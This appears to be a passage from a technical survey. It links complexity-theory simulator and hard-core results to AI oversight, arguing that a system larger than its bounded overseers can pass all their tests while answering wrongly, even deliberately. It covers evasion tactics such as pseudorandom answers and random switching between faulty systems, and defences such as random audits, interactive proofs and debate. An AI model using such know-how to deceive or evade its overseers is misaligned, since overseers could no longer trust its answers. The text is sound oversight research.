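We can build such an h with the iterative procedure from the simulator theorem. Its testers may now use the current value of h(x) as well as x, but the energy argument still works because it applies to each step separately. If both conditions hold with error γ, the density is at least 2δ - γ. Adding weight γ on other inputs raises the density to 2δ, and the margin is then at most γ/(2δ). So γ = 2εδ is small enough, and the procedure takes at most 1/(4ε²δ²) steps. In the numerical example this is 250,000 steps, four times the bound for density δ.

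Ordinary multiaccuracy together with calibration would not be enough for μ*. The next example has one tester c and six inputs.

| Input | f | c | h | μ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | -1 | -1 | 0 | 1 |
| C and D | +1 | -1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| E | +1 | +1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| F | -1 | +1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The predictor h is calibrated, because f averages 0 on A and B and 1/2 on the rest. It is also perfectly multiaccurate, because the sum of c(f - h) is +2 on A and B and -2 on the rest, and these cancel. But c is always right on A and B, so h is not multicalibrated. The weights μ* reduce the second sum more than the first, and under the resulting distribution c is right with probability 7/12. Weighted multiaccuracy rules out this advantage without requiring the errors to cancel separately for each value of h.

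Calibration makes a similar difference in learning. Let α = E[c(x)f(x)] be the correlation of the best tester with f. The inequality of Trevisan and colleagues allows a simulator twice the error of the best tester, so it guarantees h only a correlation of 2α - 1, which is not positive if α is 1/2 or less. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues show that such a predictor can indeed be useless. An example with a single tester c divides the inputs as follows, with c equal to +1 on half of each row.

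| Share of inputs | f | h |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | c | c |
| 1/4 | -c | c |
| 1/4 | c | -c |

Both f and h have correlation 1/2 with c, so h is multiaccurate. But f is +1 half the time whether h is +1 or -1, so no function of h predicts f better than guessing. This result extends to any class of testers that some pseudorandom function can fool.

If h is also calibrated, its sign correlates with f at least as well as the best tester c does. When indistinguishability and calibration both hold exactly, the correlation α between c and f satisfies α = E[cf] = E[ch] ≤ E[|h|], and by calibration E[|h|] equals the correlation between f and the sign of h.

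### Hard-core measures as noise

Gopalan and colleagues reinterpret a hard-core measure as a way of adding noise to the labels. They keep x uniformly random, rather than drawing it according to μ, and flip the label f(x) with probability (1 - μ(x))/2, so the noisy label has mean μ(x)f(x). If μ is hard-core, no tester can distinguish the noisy labels from fair coin tosses. They call this kind of noise a *masking channel*.

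The less noise a masking channel needs, the harder the function must be. Every tester is wrong on about half of the noisy labels, so if the channel flips only a fraction 1/2 - δ of the labels, the tester must be wrong on about a fraction δ of the true ones. In the eight-input example, the channel replaces the labels of inputs 1 to 6 with coin tosses and leaves those of 7 and 8 unchanged. It flips 3/8 of the labels on average, so δ = 1/8.

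The greatest possible density turns out to equal the solution of a standard learning problem. Let a(x) = Σ λ_i c_i(x) be a weighted sum of testers, which may have any real values. Its *hinge loss* on x is

max(0, 1 - a(x)f(x)),

which is zero when a(x) has the correct sign and absolute value at least 1. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the minimum over all coefficients λ_i of

E[max(0, 1 - a(x)f(x))] + ε Σ|λ_i|

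equals the greatest density E[μ] of a measure with |E[μ(x)c(x)f(x)]| ≤ ε for every tester c.

The proof is again an exchange of minimum and maximum. The hinge loss on x is the largest value of μ(x)(1 - a(x)f(x)) over weights μ(x) between 0 and 1. The problem is therefore to choose the λ_i to minimise

E[μ(x)] - Σ λ_i E[μ(x)c_i(x)f(x)] + ε Σ|λ_i|

when the opponent chooses μ to maximise it. Now let the opponent choose μ first. If some tester has a correlation E[μ(x)c_i(x)f(x)] above ε in absolute value, a large enough λ_i makes the expression as negative as we like. Otherwise, the best choice is to set every λ_i to 0, which leaves E[μ]. The opponent therefore picks the densest measure that satisfies the constraints. Von Neumann's theorem does not directly cover this game, because the coefficients are unbounded and the payoff is not linear in them. Gopalan and colleagues use Fenchel's duality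 theorem from convex analysis, which implies von Neumann's.

In the eight-input example with ε = 0, both sides equal 1/4. The densest hard-core measure is the set {7, 8}, as in Nisan's game, which has density 2/8.

Any sum λ1c1 + λ2c2 has the same value s = λ1 - λ2 on inputs 7 and 8, so its hinge losses there are max(0, 1 - s) and max(0, 1 + s), which add up to at least 2. With λ1 = λ2 = 1/2, the sum is (c1 + c2)/2, which has loss 0 on inputs 1 to 6 and loss 1 on each of 7 and 8. The minimum average hinge loss is therefore also 2/8, which is 2δ for δ = 1/8.

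The equality also explains the earlier example of three testers that are each wrong on a different input. Their sum has the correct sign and absolute value 1 everywhere, so its hinge loss is 0 and no measure of positive density is hard-core with ε = 0.

The factor of 2 in Holenstein's density comes from the ratio between hinge loss and error rate. Limiting a(x) to the range from -1 to 1 never increases the hinge loss, which is then |f(x) - a(x)|. This is twice the probability that a random threshold t between -1 and 1 gives the wrong label. If the average hinge loss were below 2δ, some threshold would be wrong on less than a fraction δ of inputs. So if f is δ-hard for thresholds of weighted sums of testers, the average hinge loss is at least 2δ, and there is a hard-core measure of at least that density. Gopalan and colleagues trace this factor to work on learning by Adam Kalai, Adam Klivans,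 Yishay Mansour and Rocco Servedio.

To apply this to circuits, we also need a nearly optimal sum with few testers. Gopalan and colleagues state that poly(1/ε) testers are enough, but omit the proof.

### More than two labels

With k labels, a hard-core measure should make the labels look uniform over all k, but a high error rate no longer guarantees that such a measure exists. Suppose there are three possible labels, and f assigns each input label 1 or 2 at random. Every small circuit is wrong about half the time, but label 3 never occurs, so no reweighting of the inputs can make the three labels equally common.

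A masking channel can still hide the labels because it may change them unevenly. If it leaves each label alone with probability 2/3 and otherwise replaces it with label 3, all three labels become equally likely. Gopalan and colleagues compare three kinds of evidence that a function is hard, each matching a different generalisation of the hinge loss. For k ≥ 3, these guarantees hold if suitable combinations of testers have an error rate of at least δ.

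| Quantity | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|
| Density of a measure on which the labels look uniform | 0 |
| Probability that the best masking channel leaves a label unchanged | 4δ/k |
| Probability that a substitute label, indistinguishable from the true one, differs from it | kδ/(k - 1) |

The factors 0, 4/k and k/(k - 1) are the best possible in the comparison between hinge loss and error rate. For k = 2, each becomes 2. The example with three labels has δ = 1/2, and its channel leaves a label unchanged with probability 4δ/k = 2/3.

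The best channel may also depend on how one measures noise. Gopalan and colleagues prove that there is a *universal* channel, nearly optimal for every measure in which noise depends only on the probability of leaving the label unchanged and falls as that probability rises. The channel uses a predictor p that gives a probability for each label. Among inputs with the same prediction, it moves just enough probability from labels with probability above 1/k to those below it to make all k labels equally likely. For two labels, this is the channel given by μ*.

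A single p also works for a family of loss functions, though the channel built from it may vary with the loss. Its predictions are nearly as good as any tester's for every loss in the family, a property called *omniprediction*. If the functions involved are bounded, p requires on the order of log(k)/ε² testers. It only has to satisfy weighted forms of multiaccuracy and calibration.

### Calibration for general pseudoentropy

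A hard-core measure also splits f into two parts,

f(x) = μ(x)f(x) + (1 - μ(x))f(x).

The first part is the output of the masking channel, which testers cannot distinguish from coin tosses. They therefore cannot distinguish the second part from f, although it replaces some of f's labels with noise where μ is large. In the eight-input example, the second part is the simulator that equals f on inputs 1 to 6 and is 0 on inputs 7 and 8. The labels of f thus have pseudoentropy, because testers cannot distinguish them from labels with more randomness.

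Vadhan and Zheng extended this connection from one-bit labels to labels of ℓ = O(log n) bits. The label is indistinguishable from one with average min-entropy at least k given the input if and only if no efficient algorithm predicts the label from the input with probability noticeably above 2^(-k). The case ℓ = 1 is equivalent to Holenstein's version of the hard-core lemma.

Hu and Vadhan ask in *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* how much calibration such results require for other kinds of entropy. Let g(x) be the true distribution of the label for input x, and s(x) the simulator's. For a convex function φ, define the entropy of s as H(s) = -E[φ(s(x))]. Different choices of φ give Shannon entropy and a quantity equivalent to average min-entropy. The matching measure of how badly s predicts g is the Bregman divergence

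D(g ‖ s) = H(s) - H(g) - E[⟨g(x) - s(x), ∇φ(s(x))⟩],

where the angle brackets denote the inner product and ∇φ is the gradient of φ, or a substitute for it where φ has a corner.

If the last term is zero, the prediction error of s equals the extra entropy s has over g. The same simulator then shows both how random the labels look and how well an efficient algorithm can predict them. Hu and Vadhan therefore require multiaccuracy and, for each φ of interest, that this term be close to zero. They call the second condition *weight-restricted calibration*. For one-bit labels and min-entropy, it requires only that f - h be nearly uncorrelated with the sign of h.

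Weight-restricted calibration greatly reduces the simulator's running time when there are many labels. With full multicalibration, the running time is a polynomial raised to the power 2^ℓ, so 10-bit labels give an exponent of 1,024. With weight-restricted calibration, it is only polynomial in 2^ℓ for Shannon entropy and min-entropy. Hu and Vadhan prove that multicalibration requires exponential dependence on the number of labels, even with a single very simple tester. The same lower bound applies to ordinary multiaccuracy combined with full calibration. The speedup therefore requires restricting the calibration condition to the entropies of interest, and this restriction helps only if the gradients of φ are themselves easy to compute.

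## What a bounded overseer can conclude when every test is passed

Suppose an AI system answers yes-or-no questions, and an overseer with less computing power reads each question and answer and accepts or rejects the answer. The simulator theorem implies that passing every test such overseers can run does not, in general, show that the system's answers are correct, because some system passes all of those tests whatever the correct answers are. Trevisan and colleagues proved the theorem with complexity theory in mind and do not discuss AI oversight, so this application is an inference from their result.

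### Overseers as testers

Let A(x, y) be 1 if the overseer accepts answer y to question x, and 0 otherwise, with y = 1 for yes and y = 0 for no. Let g(x) be the probability that the correct answer is yes, which is 0 or 1 for a question with a definite answer. The overseer accepts the correct answer to x with probability

g(x)A(x, 1) + (1 - g(x))A(x, 0) = A(x, 0) + g(x)(A(x, 1) - A(x, 0)).

If the system says yes with probability h(x), the same formula with h in place of g gives the probability that the overseer accepts its answer. Subtracting the two and averaging over questions, we find that the overseer's acceptance rates for the correct answers and for the system's answers differ by

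E[(A(x, 1) - A(x, 0))(g(x) - h(x))].

The overseer therefore acts as the tester c(x) = A(x, 1) - A(x, 0), which is 1 if the overseer accepts only yes, -1 if it accepts only no, and 0 if it gives both the same verdict. Casacuberta and colleagues mention this translation in a footnote, and Dwork and Tankala state the simulator theorem directly for testers that read both x and y.

If the iterative proof starts from h = 1/2, it builds h from fewer than 1/(4ε²) of these differences, or 2,500 for ε = 0.01. Computing each difference takes two runs of an overseer, one for each answer, so the system is at most about 5,000 times as large as one overseer, plus the gates that add up the results.

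Such a system only computes how a few thousand overseers would react to each answer, then adds or subtracts each reaction. The correct answers affect only whose reactions are added and whose are subtracted. The system can therefore pass every test without computing anything about a question that the overseers couldn't work out together.

In the eight-input example, overseer 1 accepts an answer when it agrees with c1, and overseer 2 accepts an answer when it agrees with c2. The table compares four systems that all answer questions 1 to 6 correctly. The numbers are averages over the coin flips.

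| Answers to 7 and 8 | Wrong answers | Accepted by overseer 1 | Accepted by overseer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and -1 (correct) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| A coin flip on each | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| -1 and +1 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| +1 and +1 | 1 | 8 | 6 |

The overseers cannot tell the first three systems apart, although one makes no mistakes and another gets both 7 and 8 wrong.

### Four premises and their objections

The argument against certification has four premises:

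- The overseers belong to a fixed class.
- The questions come from a fixed distribution.
- Each verdict depends only on a question and its answer.
- The system has a larger computing budget than the overseers.

Under these premises, there is always a system that every overseer accepts about as often as it would accept the correct answers. If no system of that size can compute the correct answers, this one gives some wrong answers and still passes, so passing alone does not establish correctness.

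Real overseers improve, and someone may invent a new test after the system is finished. In the example, a third overseer who knows the answers to 7 and 8 would catch both of the faulty systems that pass. However, the class of overseers is still fixed once the new one is added, and some larger system passes its tests too.

This contest between new tests and larger systems must end. Whenever a new overseer finds a gap above ε, the developer can correct the system as in the iterative proof. By the energy argument, the developer will make fewer than 2,500 such corrections for ε = 0.01, however the overseers find their tests. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar argument about predictors that gain access to richer data. New tests improve the system as long as someone can supply the correct answers needed to run them.

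The distribution of questions may also change. If question 7 came up twice as often and question 8 never did, overseer 1 would accept all of the correct answers but only seven in eight of the coin-flipping system's answers. The theorem holds for every distribution, so a developer who knows the new distribution can build another system to match it. Overseers who cannot distinguish question 7 from question 8 also cannot choose question 7 more often.

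Testers can concentrate on topics they recognise, but the original tests already cover these to some extent. If a topic makes up a fraction p of the questions, an overall gap of at most ε implies a gap of at most ε/p within the topic. With ε = 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1 for a topic with 10% of the questions, but for a topic with 1% or less the bound is at least 1, which every system meets. A system could therefore pass on the original distribution and still fail the tests on such a topic.

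Positive guarantees often rely on the same premise. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), for example, assumes a fixed distribution of prompts and a fixed generator of responses in its certificate for a language model judge. Such a certificate does not cover a new generator trained to exploit the judge.

The strongest objection is to the third premise, because overseers can often see more than one question and its answer. An overseer who asks the same question twice might catch a system that flips a new coin each time. The system can avoid this by using a pseudorandom function to fix its coin flips in advance. Casacuberta and colleagues note that whether h is deterministic matters little in the simulator theorem. Follow-up questions about related cases are much harder for the system to withstand.

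### How much access changes

Dwork, Kim and colleagues distinguish four levels of access. They imagine a medical board that audits a program that predicts whether patients will survive five years. The board receives patients' files with either the real outcomes or outcomes drawn with the predicted probabilities, and has to tell which it received. The table gives the size of a predictor that passes, ignoring constants, where s is the size of the board's tests and d is the number of bits in a patient's file.

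| Level | What the board can use | Size of a predictor that passes |
|---|---|---|
| No access | A patient's file and outcome | s/ε² |
| Sample access | Also the prediction for that patient | s/ε² |
| Oracle access | Predictions for any q patients it chooses | s · q^(O(1/ε²)) |
| Code access | The program itself | d^(2^(O(1/ε²))) |

The last row is for tests of polynomial size. A predictor that passes exists at every level, and its size never depends on how complex the real outcomes are. But its size rises steeply with the level of access. With the constants set to 1, ε = 0.1 and ten queries, under sample access the predictor is 100 times as large as a test, and under oracle access it is 10^100 times as large.

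These sizes are upper bounds, but Dwork and colleagues also give evidence that oracle access makes passing much harder. Their example uses k-cliques, which are sets of k vertices in a graph where every two vertices in the set are joined by an edge. To check a count of k-cliques, an overseer can ask the system, for each vertex, how many (k - 1)-cliques are among its neighbours. The sum of the answers counts every k-clique k times. Other overseers check the answers about (k - 1)-cliques in the same way, and so on down to cliques small enough to count directly.

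A system that passes all these tests must count large cliques correctly on most graphs, although no overseer could count them alone in the time available. The full proof uses yes-or-no questions derived from the counts and adds a reduction that tolerates occasional wrong answers. If counting k-cliques in a graph with n vertices takes time n^(Ω(k)), as many complexity theorists believe, no fixed polynomial in the overseers' complexity and 1/ε bounds the size of the systems that pass.

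The advantage of oracle access comes from follow-up questions that depend on the case the overseer has to judge. Suppose instead that the overseer can query the system as much as it likes before seeing the case, but keeps only a short summary. Dwork and colleagues show that this gives circuits no more power than sample access, because a circuit could have had the same summary built in from the start. They conclude that auditors of risk-prediction programs should at least be able to query the programs, rather than only see past predictions.

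For AI oversight, this suggests that the argument is much weaker against overseers who can ask follow-up questions or inspect the system's code. The theorem still gives a system that passes every test, but that system may be too large for anyone to build.

The final premise fails if the overseers are as large as the system. For ε = 0.1, the construction above needs a system about 50 times as large as one overseer, so it does not apply when two models of equal size check each other. Supersimulators show that, for any set of correct answers, a system can still pass the tests of much larger overseers at some sizes. Larger overseers help most when they can work out the correct answers themselves, as in the hash-function counterexample of Trevisan and colleagues.

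### What passing certifies

If a system passes every test, then every statistic the class can measure is within ε of its correct value. For example, suppose an overseer accepts an answer exactly when it is yes and the question is about medicine. If the system passes, the fraction of all questions that are medical and receive a yes is within ε of the correct fraction. The same holds for any other topic the class can recognise, and for any rule combining the question and the answer that the class can compute.

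In the eight-input example, passing certifies more than averages, because it shows that the system answers each of questions 1 to 6 correctly. On those questions, both overseers accept a correct answer and reject a wrong one. They disagree about questions 7 and 8, so exactly one of them accepts the system's answer to each, whatever it is. Together they therefore accept two answers for every correct answer on questions 1 to 6, plus two more for questions 7 and 8. Correct answers receive 14 acceptances in total, and the system can match that only if all six of its answers to questions 1 to 6 are correct.

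On inputs 7 and 8, the two tests certify only that the system outputs +1 as often as -1 overall. Flipping a coin for each input satisfies this condition, as does giving two correct answers or two wrong ones.

More generally, the guarantee depends on how well the overseers can answer the questions themselves. Suppose an overseer can compute answers that are wrong on a fraction e of questions, and it accepts the system's answers when they agree with its own. It accepts the correct answers with probability 1 - e, so it rejects a passing system with probability at most e + ε. If it accepts a wrong answer, then its own answer was wrong too, which happens with probability at most e. The system's error rate is therefore at most

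2e + ε.

This restates, in terms of acceptance rates, Trevisan and colleagues' bound on how well a simulator approximates a function. For ε = 0.01, an overseer with an error rate of 5% can certify that the system's error rate is at most 11%. If the overseer's error rate is 25%, the bound is 51%, which is useless for yes-or-no questions. The factor of 2 is necessary, as the opposite answers to 7 and 8 show.

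If the class can check answers perfectly, e is 0 and passing does certify correctness. In the notation with labels -1 and +1, this means that the correct function f is itself one of the testers. Then

E[f(x)(f(x) - h(x))] = 1 - E[f(x)h(x)],

which is twice the system's error rate. If no tester's advantage exceeds ε, the error rate is at most ε/2. The bound in terms of acceptance rates is ε instead, because the advantage in this notation is twice the difference in acceptance rates.

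The class may be able to check answers on only a recognisable set of questions. An overseer can then accept every answer outside the set and only correct answers inside it. If the set covers a fraction p of the questions, a passing system is wrong on at most a fraction ε/p of the set, which is 5% for ε = 0.01 and p = 0.2.

The partition proof of the hard-core lemma showed that, for some functions, no small circuit can recognise a balanced hard-core set. An overseer may therefore know that a passing system could be wrong on 10% of questions without being able to tell which ones to distrust.

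When the answer is only yes or no, checking it is about as hard as finding it. An overseer that accepts exactly the correct answers can answer any question itself by testing whether it would accept "yes". An overseer that can certify these answers perfectly therefore doesn't need the system, except perhaps to save time.

Longer answers can be much easier to check than to find. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, give the example of finding values that make a Boolean formula true. This is NP-hard, but an overseer can easily substitute the proposed values and evaluate the formula. If a correct system always finds valid values, a system that passes this test gives invalid ones with probability at most ε. This is compatible with the simulator theorem because the known simulators for long answers need an amount of computation that grows exponentially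 with the length of the answer. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) suggests that a suitable protocol may also let a verifier check a claim without reproducing the computation behind it.

None of these guarantees rules out hidden abilities. Working from a different model, Mahran (2026) argues in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that behavioural tests can show that a system draws a distinction, but can show that it does not only if the system cooperates.

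### Acceptance rates

Suppose ε is 0.01 and an overseer accepts a sound system's answers with probability 0.95. If an unsound system passes all the tests, the overseer accepts its answers with probability at least 0.94. If the overseer initially considers the two systems equally likely, one acceptance raises the probability that the system is sound from 50% to at most about 50.3%.

Acceptance is still evidence against cruder failures. If the alternative were a faulty system whose answers the overseer accepts only 60% of the time, one acceptance would raise the probability that the system is not faulty from 50% to about 61%, and repeated acceptances would soon make this nearly certain. The strength of the evidence from passing therefore depends on how likely the system is to be a simulator.

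An overseer can also judge a batch of k independent questions together. Suppose we replace the correct answers in the batch with the system's answers one at a time. With the other k - 1 questions and answers fixed, the overseer is an ordinary single-question tester, so each replacement changes its acceptance rate by at most ε, and all k change it by at most kε. For ε = 0.01 and k = 10, an overseer that accepts a batch of correct answers with probability 0.95 accepts a batch of the system's answers with probability at least 0.85. This lower bound decreases as k grows and reaches zero at k = 95.

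The gap can grow this fast at first. Suppose an overseer never rejects a correct answer but rejects one in 100 of the unsound system's answers, and it rejects a batch if it rejects any answer in it. The probability that it rejects an unsound batch is 9.6% for 10 answers, 63% for 100 and 99.3% for 500. If it also rejects some correct answers, it must compare the two systems' acceptance rates. If those rates are 0.95 and 0.94, it needs thousands of questions to tell the systems apart reliably.

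The developer can compensate for batches of size k by using ε/k in place of ε, but the bound on the system's size then grows with k². For ε = 0.01 and batches of 10, the construction uses up to 500,000 runs of an overseer instead of 5,000.

These calculations assume that the overseer knows how often it would accept correct answers. Without that rate for comparison, an acceptance rate of 0.94 is hard to interpret. The medical board can get real outcomes from old files, but there may be no such record for questions that no human can answer. Overseers may then be weaker than the testers in the theorem, which can compare the two rates.

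Overseers who only want high acceptance rates have a further problem. In the last row of the earlier table, the system answers +1 to both 7 and 8. Overseer 1 accepts all eight of its answers but only seven of the correct ones. A developer who trained only for this overseer's approval would therefore prefer this system to the correct one. Requiring indistinguishability would rule it out, since its acceptance rate is higher than the correct system's.

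Dwork, Kim and colleagues draw the same distinction when they compare their work with research on forecasting. In that field, a test has a built-in meaning, and passing it more often is better. A distinguisher's output has no such meaning, and the aim is for predicted outcomes to make it output 1 as often as real outcomes do. For example, a distinguisher might output 1 more often when two groups' average outcomes are more similar. If the groups really differ, a predictor that makes it output 1 more often than real outcomes do is less accurate.

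### Passing as the standard for a good predictor

Dwork and colleagues treat passing every test as a goal. They study predictions such as a patient's chance of surviving for five years. We can observe whether the patient survives, but not a true probability to compare with the prediction. They call a predictor *outcome indistinguishable* for a class of testers if no tester in the class can tell real outcomes from outcomes drawn with the predicted probabilities.

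Suppose half of the patients will certainly survive and half will certainly die, but no efficient procedure can guess which group a patient belongs to noticeably better than chance. Dwork and colleagues argue that predicting 1/2 for everyone then captures the best understanding that is computationally feasible. They also consider a stricter standard that requires testers to be unable to tell the predictions from the true probabilities themselves. Meeting it against even very simple testers would require predictions almost exactly equal to the true probabilities, which is generally impossible.

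Outcome indistinguishability also helps with decisions. Suppose a hospital chooses treatments with a rule that the class can compute, and it scores each result between 0 and 1. Then the average score it expects from the predictions is close to the average score it will get. This follows from the formula for acceptance rates, with the score in place of the verdict.

The same theorem also supports a sceptical reading. Dwork and colleagues point out that their constructions can produce an incorrect model that no efficient inspection can detect. This is tolerable for forecasts and for policies that affect many people, because the averages are right and nobody with similar resources could do much better. It is more serious when an overseer relies on individual answers to questions with definite answers, such as whether a particular program contains a security flaw. A system that has the correct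 answers to 7 and 8 could deliberately give the opposite ones and still pass.

Requiring the system to state its probabilities removes part of this danger. Under sample access, which corresponds to multicalibration, an overseer can separately check the answers the system is certain of, which exposes the system with the opposite answers to 7 and 8. If the overseers must find no difference at all, the only systems in the example that pass are the correct one and the one that states a probability of 1/2 on 7 and 8. The second leaves those questions open but warns the overseer about them. The check again requires the correct answers to a sample of questions.

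For oversight, then, outcome indistinguishability is a reasonable standard for stated probabilities but a poor one for bare answers.

### Whether training produces such systems

The simulator theorem shows that a passing system exists, but not that training would find it. Each step of the iterative proof requires a successful tester and enough correct answers to measure that tester's advantage. Casacuberta and colleagues note that learning a simulator from labelled examples may be computationally hard even when the function itself is easy to compute.

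Cao and Vempala prove a result in the other direction for language models. They consider recurrent neural networks, which read text one token at a time and keep a running memory. They show that training these networks to minimise the usual next-token prediction loss can yield a model whose continuations are hard to tell from the training text. No distinguisher of limited size that looks at only k tokens at a time can do so with an advantage above ε.

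The proof is again an energy argument. Given a distinguisher with advantage α, one could build a slightly larger network whose loss per token is lower by at least α²/(4k). The loss cannot keep falling by this much, so at most sizes a slightly larger network lowers it by less. Cao and Vempala choose a size at random, train a model of that size and a slightly larger one, and compare the losses. If the difference is less than ε²/(4k), no distinguisher of the given size has an advantage above ε against the smaller model. With probability at least 0.9, two sizes are enough. The training never uses a distinguisher, so a model can end up passing tests that nobody applied to it.

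The theorem assumes that training minimises the loss for each size, which gradient descent may not do. The model's size is polynomial in k and 1/ε, but the bound on its running time is exponential in k. The model also matches the training text rather than the truth, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to avoid errors in the text that the distinguishers cannot detect.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, proposes a debate in which the simulator helps the overseers. One AI system, the prover, splits a claim into q smaller claims. A second, the estimator, assigns them probabilities, and the prover tries to show where these are wrong. If the prover has hidden a single false claim where neither system can find it, the estimator can give each smaller claim a 1/q probability of being false, and the prover cannot reliably point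 to a large error.

In general, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use outcome indistinguishability to show that the estimator can find probabilities that the prover cannot distinguish from the correct answers with an advantage above δ. The estimator needs a circuit of size on the order of q · 2^(3q)/δ² that can call the prover's strategy. For q = 3 and δ = 0.1, the size is about 150,000, ignoring constants. The size is exponential in q because the estimator must represent a probability for each of the 2^q combinations of answers. The estimator does not need to know which claim is false, because the prover gains only from errors that the prover can find.

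## How a bounded overseer can certify more

The argument against certification has four premises, and each can fail. Overseers can certify more if they know that the system is too small to be a simulator, if they have more computing power themselves, if they can ask follow-up questions, or if they can see how the system reaches its answers.

### Random audits

Suppose questions fall into 20 topics, each faulty system answers every question in one topic wrongly, and each overseer can check only one topic. A developer who knows which overseer will run the audit can deliver a system that fails on a different topic. If the overseer is chosen uniformly at random after delivery, any faulty system is caught with probability 1/20. No other way of choosing the overseer guarantees a higher probability, because the developer can also choose the bad topic at random.

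The minimax theorem extends this to the convex set formed by any finite list of faulty systems and all random choices among them. If each member of this set has a tester with an advantage of at least ε against it, then a single mixture of testers has an expected advantage of at least ε against every member. In the example, ε is 1/20 rather than 1 because the set includes the system with a random bad topic. The overseers can publish their mixture, as long as they draw the tester after the developer has committed to a system.

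By the sparse-strategy theorem of Lipton and Young, a short list of testers does almost as well. Suppose there are a million faulty systems and the overseers never reject correct answers. Suppose also that for every random choice among the faulty systems, some overseer rejects an answer with probability at least 0.1. Then there is a list of

ln(10^6)/(2 · 0.05²) ≈ 2,764

overseers such that one drawn at random rejects an answer from any of the faulty systems with probability at least 0.05. After 90 independent audits, each with a fresh overseer and question, a faulty system survives with probability below 1%. A trillion faulty systems would only double the length of the list. But if every system with a billion-bit description might be faulty, the bound is about 139 billion overseers.

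Lipton and Young also prove that a shorter list is enough if we only need at least one overseer on it to succeed, rather than one picked at random. Here, 256 overseers are enough to ensure that, for each faulty system, at least one of them rejects its answers with probability at least 0.05. But we don't know in advance which one will succeed, so we would have to run all 256 overseers 90 times each, which takes 23,040 audits instead of 90.

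Random audits can fail if each faulty system is detectable but a mixture of them is not. In the eight-input example, suppose systems A and B both answer questions 1 to 6 correctly, but A answers +1 to questions 7 and 8 while B answers -1 to both. The table gives the average number of answers that each overseer accepts.

| Answers | Overseer 1 | Overseer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | 7 |
| System A | 8 | 6 |
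| System B | 6 | 8 |
| A or B, with equal probability | 7 | 7 |

Overseer 2 catches A and overseer 1 catches B, each with an advantage of 1/8. If we choose overseer 1 with probability p, our advantage is (1 - 2p)/8 against A and (2p - 1)/8 against B, so no value of p gives a positive advantage against both. We could catch either system by running both overseers on many questions and comparing each acceptance rate with 7/8. But a developer who switches between A and B at random for every question would pass this check.

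If soundness only requires answering +1 as often as -1 on questions 7 and 8, the mixture of A and B is sound and the overseers are right to accept it. If soundness requires answering every question correctly, the mixture is unsound, but neither overseer can detect this.

The first proof of the simulator theorem used the same kind of game to show that no universal tester exists when the other player can choose any simple function. Random audits can therefore work only if no mixture of the faulty systems is a simulator for the correct answers, for example because all the systems are too small.

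### A larger computing budget

Overseers with more computing power may catch systems that passed before, though some larger system will still pass. The earlier construction needs about 1/(2ε²) runs of an overseer to reduce every gap to ε, so a system R times as large as an overseer can reduce every gap to about 1/√(2R).

| R | Largest gap left for any overseer |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.01 |
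| 500,000 | 0.001 |

If both budgets grow tenfold, R and the gap stay the same. If only the overseers' budget grows a hundredfold, the construction guarantees a gap ten times as large. Detecting a gap of ε between two acceptance rates generally takes on the order of 1/ε² questions, so the overseers may then need only a hundredth as many questions.

A larger budget may also reduce the overseer's own error rate e. This would lower the earlier bound of 2e + ε on the system's error rate, even if the system has grown just as fast and the ratio is unchanged.

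Passing an overseer's tests also certifies more when the overseer is large enough to run the system itself. Dwork and Tankala observe that if a simulator passes against testers slightly larger than itself, its stated probabilities are approximately calibrated after rounding, because such a tester can compute the simulator's prediction and check it. If the testers can also run one of the original tests, the simulator is multicalibrated. If the testers are q times as large as the simulator, it also passes tests that query it q times. Passing still does not certify correct answers, since a supersimulator can pass without giving them.

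### Questioning a powerful prover

In an *interactive proof*, a verifier with little computing power questions a powerful prover that it does not trust. The sum-check protocol, by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, lets the verifier check the value of a sum that has far too many terms for it to add up itself.

For a small case, write the eight inputs as three bits each, so that input 1 is 000, input 2 is 001 and input 8 is 111. The polynomial

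P(x1, x2, x3) = (1 - x1)(1 - x2) + x2(1 - x3)

is 1 on the inputs where f is +1 and 0 on the others. Its sum over all eight inputs is therefore 4. All calculations are modulo 101, and the variables may take any value from 0 to 100, not just 0 and 1.

Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 5. In the first round, the verifier asks for the sum over x2 and x3 as a function of x1. The correct reply is 3 - 2x1, which is 3 for the first four inputs and 1 for the last four. The verifier does not know the correct reply and checks only that the reply it receives is a straight line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total. To support the total of 5, the prover must send a different line, such as 3 - x1.

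The verifier then picks a random number r from 0 to 100 and asks the prover to justify the value of its line at r. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so this value is wrong with probability at least 100/101. If r is 10, for example, the prover has to defend the value 94, but the correct value is 84.

The false claim about eight terms has become a false claim about four, in which x1 is 10. Two more rounds replace x2 and x3 with random numbers in the same way. The last claim is about the value of P at a single point, which the verifier can compute from the formula. The prover succeeds with probability at most 3/101.

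According to lecture notes from MIT, when the polynomials have degree d, a false reply goes undetected in a round with probability at most d divided by the number of values a variable can take. With 100 variables, degree 3 in each variable and about 10^12 possible values for each, a false claim about a sum of 2^100 terms goes undetected through all 100 rounds with probability at most about 3 in 10 billion.

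This bound holds for provers of any size, including larger simulators. The simulator theorem does not apply because the verdict depends on replies to random questions that the verifier asks after the prover has made its claim. Adi Shamir built on the protocol to show that a polynomial-time verifier can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

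However, the last step requires a formula for P. If the eight labels were a person's judgements, the verifier would generally need all eight to compute P at a random point, and the protocol would save nothing. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models human judgement as a black box and notes that Shamir's theorem is false for computations that consult one.

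### Adding an opponent

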